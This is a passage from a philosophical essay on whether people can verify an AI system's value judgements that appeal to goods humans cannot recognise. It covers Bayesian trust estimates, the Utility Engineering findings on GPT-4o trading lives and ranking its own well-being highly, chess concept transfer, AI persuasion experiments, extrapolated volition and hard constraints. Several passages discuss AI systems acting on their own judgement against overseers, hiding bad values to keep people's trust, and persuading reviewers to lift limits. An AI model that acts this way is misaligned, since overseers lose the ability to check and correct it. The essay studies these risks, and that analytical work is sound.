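Even if a machine knew every good and every link perfectly, the skeptical theses would give us no reason to think that it cared about any of them. A con artist, for example, may understand very well what a pensioner's savings mean to her and not care. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes as the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The paper adds that being very good at finding means to an end is different from having particular ends.

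Danaher has some sympathy for the opposite view. He thinks that if there are objectively verifiable moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. He also notes Swinburne's argument that omniscience may imply perfect goodness. If they are right, a machine's superior knowledge of goods would be some evidence of good character.

The claim about discovery is more plausible than the claim about action. Intelligence helps in finding out most things, but people often do what they know is wrong. Swinburne's argument is also about a being that knows everything, whereas a machine could know far more than any human about proteins and less than most about friendship.

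Someone who defends a machine's choice by appealing to an unknown good therefore has to claim that the good exists and is great enough, that the machine recognised it, and that the machine acted for its sake. If each of these three claims has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole defence has a 12.5 per cent chance. A theist has to argue only for the first claim, because God's knowledge and goodness guarantee the other two.

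### Five explanations of the same choice

In the earlier example, a system halted a promising medical trial, and several thousand people died as a result. If the people who review that decision think it was clearly wrong, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Was the choice right? |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown good | The money went towards something of great value that people can't recognise | Perhaps, if the system had the authority |
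| An unknown link | The money went to a second drug that will save more people, through a mechanism nobody has noticed | Probably |
| A better weighing | People saw the same benefits and harms but misjudged their size | Probably |
| A mistake | The system wanted to save lives but misread the trial's data | No |
| Different values | The system was pursuing something that wasn't worth the deaths | No |

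The first explanation includes preventing an evil that nobody has thought of. ST1 and ST2 allow for this explanation, and ST4 allows for a better weighing. But the theses don't make either explanation more likely than a mistake or bad values. A choice may also have more than one explanation, as when a system finds a real link and then exaggerates its importance.

It can be very hard to tell whether someone weighs goods and evils better than we do or has different values. Someone who lets a neighbour's child die in order to save a hundred strangers abroad may seem heartless to everyone on the street, even if they have weighed the lives correctly. Philosophers also disagree about what would make one weighing better than another. A moral realist can say that the machine is right and all of humanity is wrong, but those who think value depends on human attitudes can say this only if people would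 agree with the machine after learning and reflecting enough.

### How far should our trust fall?

The following figures are invented. Call a system sound if it has good values and seldom makes serious mistakes. Before the trial, we are 90 per cent confident that the system is sound. In decisions of this kind, an unsound system makes a choice that looks clearly wrong 30 per cent of the time. If r is how often a sound system makes such a choice, the probability that this system is sound, given that it has made one, is:

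0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1 × 0.3)

If 900 of 1,000 systems are sound and r is 2 per cent, then 18 sound systems and 30 unsound ones will make a choice that looks clearly wrong. Of those 48 systems, 37.5 per cent are sound.

| How often a sound system makes such a choice (r) | Probability that this system is sound |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 2% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 100% | 97% |

The same choice could therefore make us almost certain that the system is unsound, or leave our confidence unchanged. The starting figure of 90 per cent also matters, as Collin's point about base rates implies, but it does little to support the system's soundness if r is tiny.

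The skeptical theses leave r unknown. r depends mainly on how often the best choice looks clearly wrong to people. The theses give us no reason to think that the goods, links and sizes we know of are either a good or a bad guide to what is best, so we can't say whether this is rare or common. Someone with no other information could put r anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and so the probability that the system is sound anywhere from 0 to 97 per cent. As Climenhaga argued in the case of God, the choice may still be evidence against the system, but we can't tell how strong that evidence is.

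With a machine, people usually know something about r. They can look at past decisions by human experts that seemed clearly wrong to outsiders and count how many rested on a connection the outsiders missed. Suppose the record suggests that such connections alone would make r about 2 per cent. Unknown goods could push r higher, so the probability of soundness would lie between 37.5 and 97 per cent. The lower limit isn't completely firm, since an unknown evil might outweigh some of the benefits the experts found. But there is a lower limit only because a machine, like a human expert, needs practical means to its ends. God doesn't need them, so a theist has no similar record.

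An investigation can lower the limit again. Suppose reviewers would find nine out of ten missed connections, and they have looked and found none. Missed connections then contribute only a tenth of the original 2 per cent, or 0.2 per cent, to r. If nothing else contributes, the probability that the system is sound falls to about 6 per cent. To justify much more confidence than that, someone would have to argue that an unknown good or a better weighing is reasonably likely, which the skeptical theses can't show.

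If a sound system makes such choices 2 per cent of the time, and the choices are independent, a second one would reduce our confidence that the system is sound from 37.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. But the choices may not be independent. If the second drug needs funding for several years, one hidden reason could explain a whole series of cancelled trials.

The figure for unsound systems is also uncertain, for Bostrom's reason. A system that wanted people to trust it would avoid choices that looked wrong. If an unsound system made such choices only 1 per cent of the time and a sound one 2 per cent, seeing one would raise our confidence that the system is sound from 90 to about 95 per cent. Similarly, an adviser who wants only to please rarely recommends anything unpopular, so an unpopular recommendation suggests that the adviser has other aims.

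### Language models that trade lives

Researchers have tried to measure how existing AI systems weigh one group's lives against another's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. The main set had 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid causing global devastation. They asked each question many times and in both orders, because a model with no preference may keep answering "A".

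They then looked for a set of numbers that would account for the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ, which is roughly how good the model treats it as being, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For example, if the averages are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern more closely. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

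To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each group and fitted a curve, where N is the number of people and a and b are constants for that group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers of people at which two groups' curves reach the same utility. If a is 1 for both groups and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten people in one group count for as much as one in the other.

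By this method, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist's. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the model may deny preferring people from one country over those from another if asked directly.

On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. People also respond weakly to large numbers, as in the example of a thousand deaths and a million. The models may have learned this error from human writing, though the experiment doesn't establish its source. If they did, training on human judgements can pass on the mistakes described in ST4.

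Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and after long stretches of computer code. But they measured this with correlations, which can stay high while the gaps between outcomes shrink. The exchange rates are very sensitive to those gaps. In the example above, halving the gap of 2.3 would cut the rate from 10:1 to about 3:1.

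A different kind of rewording had a large effect. One critic reran part of the experiment with the published code, but made each option state that the people it didn't save would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4, and from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. With the original wording, the model might have been judging which piece of news was better rather than choosing whom to save. When other researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it consistently treated lives from different countries as equal.

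One of the original researchers replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world. He agreed that the models have no single set of utilities, and said the rates come much closer to one to one when a model reasons before answering. But someone who later used a similar method on newer models found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex.

None of the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had a mind far greater than a human's, and their answers can be explained without an unknown good. Patterns in the training text could explain them, and so could the way the question was asked. The critics' results suggest a sixth explanation, that the system never made the tradeoff. If GPT-4o had recognised some hidden good in Japanese lives, its preference for them should not have mostly disappeared when the question mentioned who would die. Even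 a stable tradeoff rate would not show that the model was right, because a system with bad values could apply them consistently.

Agreement among models would not show it either. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping training data was the cause. If so, ten models that made the same strange tradeoff would provide little more evidence for it than one. The models' answers also don't establish how they would act. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o would let ten people die to save one.

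The researchers also tried to change the preferences of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions held back from training. But another language model played the citizens, six for each question, and the held-back questions drew on the same list of 373 outcomes as the training questions. Training can apparently change a model's stated tradeoffs when someone can supply the answers, but the experiment gives little evidence about what such a model would do in cases that no assembly, real or simulated, can judge.

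## Can people check a value judgement that goes beyond the goods they know?

Three of the five explanations for a tradeoff that looks wrong could show that the system was right. It might have found a causal link that people hadn't noticed, recognised a good that nobody has thought of, or weighed familiar goods and evils better than people do. How far people can check the system's defence depends on which of these explanations the defence relies on.

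A causal link is the easiest to check. If the system halted one trial because it judged that a second drug would save more lives, doctors can give the second drug to half of a group of patients, chosen at random, and compare the death rates. They don't need to understand why the drug works. They may have to wait years for the result, though, and they can't run such a test on something that happens only once.

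Reviewers can also learn about untested predictions from tested ones. They can test a random sample of predictions, whereas nobody can take a random sample of goods. If one prediction in 20 were false, the chance that 59 chosen at random would all come true would be less than 5 per cent, so 59 successes would be good evidence that the system is wrong less than one time in 20. But they would be little evidence about predictions that reviewers had to leave out of the sample, such as those about the next century.

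To check a claimed new good, people have to come to see its value, and sometimes a description is enough. Someone who has never heard of a public library can understand why one would be worth having, because its value comes from familiar things such as reading and sharing. If a good is of a wholly new kind, people may have to experience it to see its value. John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this sort in *Utilitarianism* (1861), holding that if nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is better.

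Suppose volunteers accept a brain implant that gives them a new kind of experience, and nearly all of them say it is worth more than anything they had known. Their testimony is some evidence that they are right, but the implant might simply make people praise it, as an addictive drug can. Their testimony would be stronger evidence if they still praised the experience after surgeons removed the implant, and still cared about their families and work as they had before. Nobody could run even this test for a good that only a non-human mind can enjoy.

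Reviewers may be unable to use either kind of check on a better weighing, because they can agree with the system about what will happen and which things are good, but disagree about how much each one matters. People can find some of their own errors by looking for inconsistencies. Someone who would give £50 to save 2,000 birds from an oil spill, and also £50 to save 200,000, is probably not responding to the number of birds. But an inconsistency doesn't show which judgement to change, and consistent judgements can still be bad. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether a system was right to give loneliness twice the weight that lonely people give it.

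### Human concepts inside a chess program

The closest experiments come from chess, where programs have outplayed the best humans for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the program had still learned the concepts that human players use.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it suggests a move. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict human concepts, such as whether a player is in check or how freely the pieces can move, from a simple weighted sum of the activations. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on others. Many of the concepts could be predicted at least in part. For many of these, the predictions were poor until about 32,000 steps into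 training and then improved rapidly.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a superhuman system, since AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But the method shows only that the activations carry information about a concept, not that AlphaZero uses it. As AlphaZero grew stronger, an older chess program's assessment of threats became easier to read from the activations, then harder. The search also has the same weakness as Eddington's net, because it can find only concepts people have already defined.

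### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a list of weights, v, that would give the preferred continuation at least as high a score at every step:

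v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t), for every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Many lists of weights might satisfy this, so the researchers looked for one with as few nonzero weights as possible. They treated each such list as a candidate concept. If a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

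They focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because a concept that separates the two versions is probably advanced. They then applied two filters to the candidate concepts.

Schut and colleagues first filtered the candidates for teachability. For each candidate, they found other positions that illustrated it. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, to see whether it learned more than it did from randomly chosen positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

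The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

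| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after the sacrifice because Black has pushed the pawn, and would be lost otherwise.

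The study is small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players this strong already do. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Why chess is easier than value

The result shows that people can learn some of the ideas a superhuman system uses. It doesn't show how many, because the researchers had discarded nearly everything that their student program couldn't learn from a few examples. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, but some may have been real insights that nobody could teach this way. A similar study of goods would also tend to find the ones that people could learn to recognise, and ST1 would still apply to the rest.

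The grandmasters also learned new ways to achieve something they already wanted, which was to win. Even the queen sacrifice was a lesson in how to win, because the point values of the pieces are only a rough guide to who will win. Players can test a different weighing of the pieces by playing on from the position. The experiment is therefore a better model for unknown links than for unknown goods.

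Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero has reliably beaten top players and earlier programs, and everyone agrees what counts as winning. But suppose a system taught people its views about the value of different lives, and researchers scored them by how often they agreed with it. Rising scores would show that the lessons had changed people's minds, but not that the system was right.

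### Is there a proof checker for value?

People can check some mathematical proofs without trusting whoever produced them. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI system generated the arguments, and people at the company helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them.

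Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. Anyone who leaves a gap must mark it with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's files contained no such gaps. Ordinary proofs are much harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published that February, had reported that the correctness of the company's attempts at other research-level problems was hard to establish without expert review.

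If a machine far better at mathematics than any human produced a proof that nobody could understand, mathematicians could still have excellent reason to accept the theorem. They would have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they could do that without following every step of the proof.

A proof checker such as Lean can also check whether a moral argument is valid. Rowe's 1979 argument would pass easily, but the dispute was always about its premise that there is pointless suffering. Likewise, "this unfamiliar good is worth 5,000 deaths" and "halting the trial will produce this good" might together imply that halting the trial is worthwhile. Lean could confirm that inference, but the result would be no evidence for or against the first premise.

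Formal checking would be more useful if a system could derive its surprising judgement from moral premises that people already accept. Many arguments against slavery worked roughly this way, starting from the belief, which slaveholders shared, that freedom is valuable. It is much harder to derive a new kind of basic good from accepted premises. No one has found a procedure that can check a claim that something is such a good the way Lean checks a proof, and philosophers don't agree on what the procedure would have to test.

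### Why being persuaded is weak evidence

People might still listen to the system's case and see whether it convinces them. The more often the system could convince them when it was wrong, the less their agreement would prove.

Suppose a claimed good has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and a system can convince people of a real good 90 per cent of the time. If it can convince them of an imaginary one only 20 per cent of the time, their being convinced raises the probability that the good is real to 82 per cent. If it can do so 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 53 per cent. So as a system gets better at convincing people of imaginary goods, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a good is real.

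Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current AI systems are in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

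The table shows how much human persuaders shifted agreement compared with the control group, and how much larger the shift was with AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
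| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them in advance and could win cash prizes. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

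The AI systems seem to have won largely by saying more. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims made in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with only 75 per cent for the number of *accurate* claims.

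Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. The researchers could check these claims with a web search, but if a system described a good that nobody had encountered, people couldn't check its description that way.

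The study is a limited guide to this problem. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary political questions, not reviewers with months to examine a decision. The effect also shrank over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect one produced by humans. Reviewers could therefore benefit from waiting before they decide. They could also limit how much the system writes, check its factual claims separately and hear an equally skilled system argue the other side. These precautions should make it harder for a bad case to persuade them, but they would still be relying on their own sense of what is valuable.

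### Working out what wiser people would want

Another approach is to have the system work out what people would value if they were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. The idea resembles Railton's account of a person's good, applied to everyone at once.

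Bostrom's *Superintelligence* places this proposal within a broader approach called indirect normativity, in which people specify a way of finding the right values instead of listing them. Someone who had permanently fixed an AI's values in 1700 would probably have built in a tolerance of slavery, and we may be making equally serious mistakes. Bostrom also considers telling the system to do what is morally right. On a realist view, that could include pursuing goods that humans would never care about, even if they were wiser. He acknowledges that what is morally best might turn out very badly for humanity.

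If our sample of goods is poor, the great advantage of indirect normativity is that nobody has to name the missing goods in advance. But people need it most where they are least able to check its answers. Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of an extrapolated wish partly by how hard it would be to explain to the person whose wish it is. In his example, Fred chooses box A because he wants a diamond and doesn't know it is in box B. Once told, he would agree at once that he wants box B. The most distant wishes are ones he would find "blankly incomprehensible". Longer extrapolations also leave more room for error. If an extrapolation takes ten steps, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent.

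Yudkowsky acknowledges that the process could go wrong. He points out that someone could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and read his wishes from the waving of its leaves. That would be obviously absurd, but if the right answer might also look absurd to us, we could easily mistake a subtler failure for wisdom.

Yudkowsky therefore sets a much stricter standard for telling the system to make something happen than for telling it not to. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop or call a programmer instead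 of guessing.

This caution protects things people might later regret losing, but it would not always protect people. An order to halt the medical trial is also an order not to do something, and thousands of patients die as a result. A defender of Yudkowsky's rule would have to count those deaths among the order's effects.

If our sample is representative, wiser people would probably want much the same things as we do. The proposal would then add few new goods. It might still correct our errors about facts and about how to weigh goods and evils, but we would risk a faulty extrapolation.

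### Argument that people can follow

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too. People would then learn about a new good before anyone acted on it, and could refuse. Yudkowsky recommends something similar between humans. He thinks that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter, because people are too ready to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good.

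There is some reason to think such explanations could work. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because Claude learned from human text, and AlphaZero developed many human concepts without any human examples. But "legitimate" has to exclude more than lying. A large number of true claims can still mislead people, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people respond to the number of claims at least as much as to their accuracy. An argument is better evidence of a good if the same method would usually fail to convince people of a good that doesn't exist.

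If our sample is poor, relying on argument means people will miss any good they can't be taught to understand, and will enjoy others only after a long delay. People may die because of the delay if the system's disputed plan really was the best one. If our sample is good, explanations should mostly be short and familiar, and the main drawback is the time people spend listening to them.

### Known evils as limits

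People could also forbid a system to do certain terrible things, whatever unknown goods anyone claims for them. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses "hard constraints" of this kind for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. It says one advantage of firm rules is that they can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. Reviewers can check whether a system helped make a weapon without having to decide whether some good beyond their understanding made it worthwhile.

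The case for such limits doesn't depend on known goods being representative. Suppose a system claims in 1,000 cases that an unknown good justifies a massacre, and the claim is true in ten of them. If people allow all 1,000 massacres, 990 will be unjustified. Refusing every time is better on average unless the average net benefit of a justified massacre is more than 99 times the average net harm of an unjustified one. Unknown goods could be that large, but by Tooley's symmetry principle, an unknown evil of that size is just as likely. People would therefore need some reason to think the system has found such a good, and its word is weak evidence if it would make the same claim when it was mistaken or lying.

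If our sample of goods is poor, a permanent limit might still deprive us of something of immense value. Limits based on known evils would also not directly protect us from evils nobody has thought of, the possibility ST2 raises. Even for familiar evils, people have to decide whose suffering counts, and a slaveholding society might have written limits that left out its slaves.

If the goods and evils we know are a representative sample, a limit is unlikely to block any great unknown good, but it may still block a familiar one. For example, a rule against flooding a village would stop a system from opening a dam to save a city downstream. Anthropic accepts that people can apply firm rules badly in situations nobody foresaw, or follow them too rigidly.

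Limits also can't cover every serious loss. A rule against ever letting patients die would be impossible to follow, because any research budget leaves some diseases without enough money. A rule against killing patients would still allow a system to halt the trial. So even a system that never crossed a limit could make tradeoffs that people had no good way to check.

People would also have to decide whether a good enough argument could ever justify lifting a limit. If they allowed this, a sufficiently persuasive system might talk them out of the limit, but if they ruled it out, they would be stuck with any mistake they made when they wrote it. A compromise would be to let people change a limit only after a long delay and an independent review, and never on the advice of the system it restricts.
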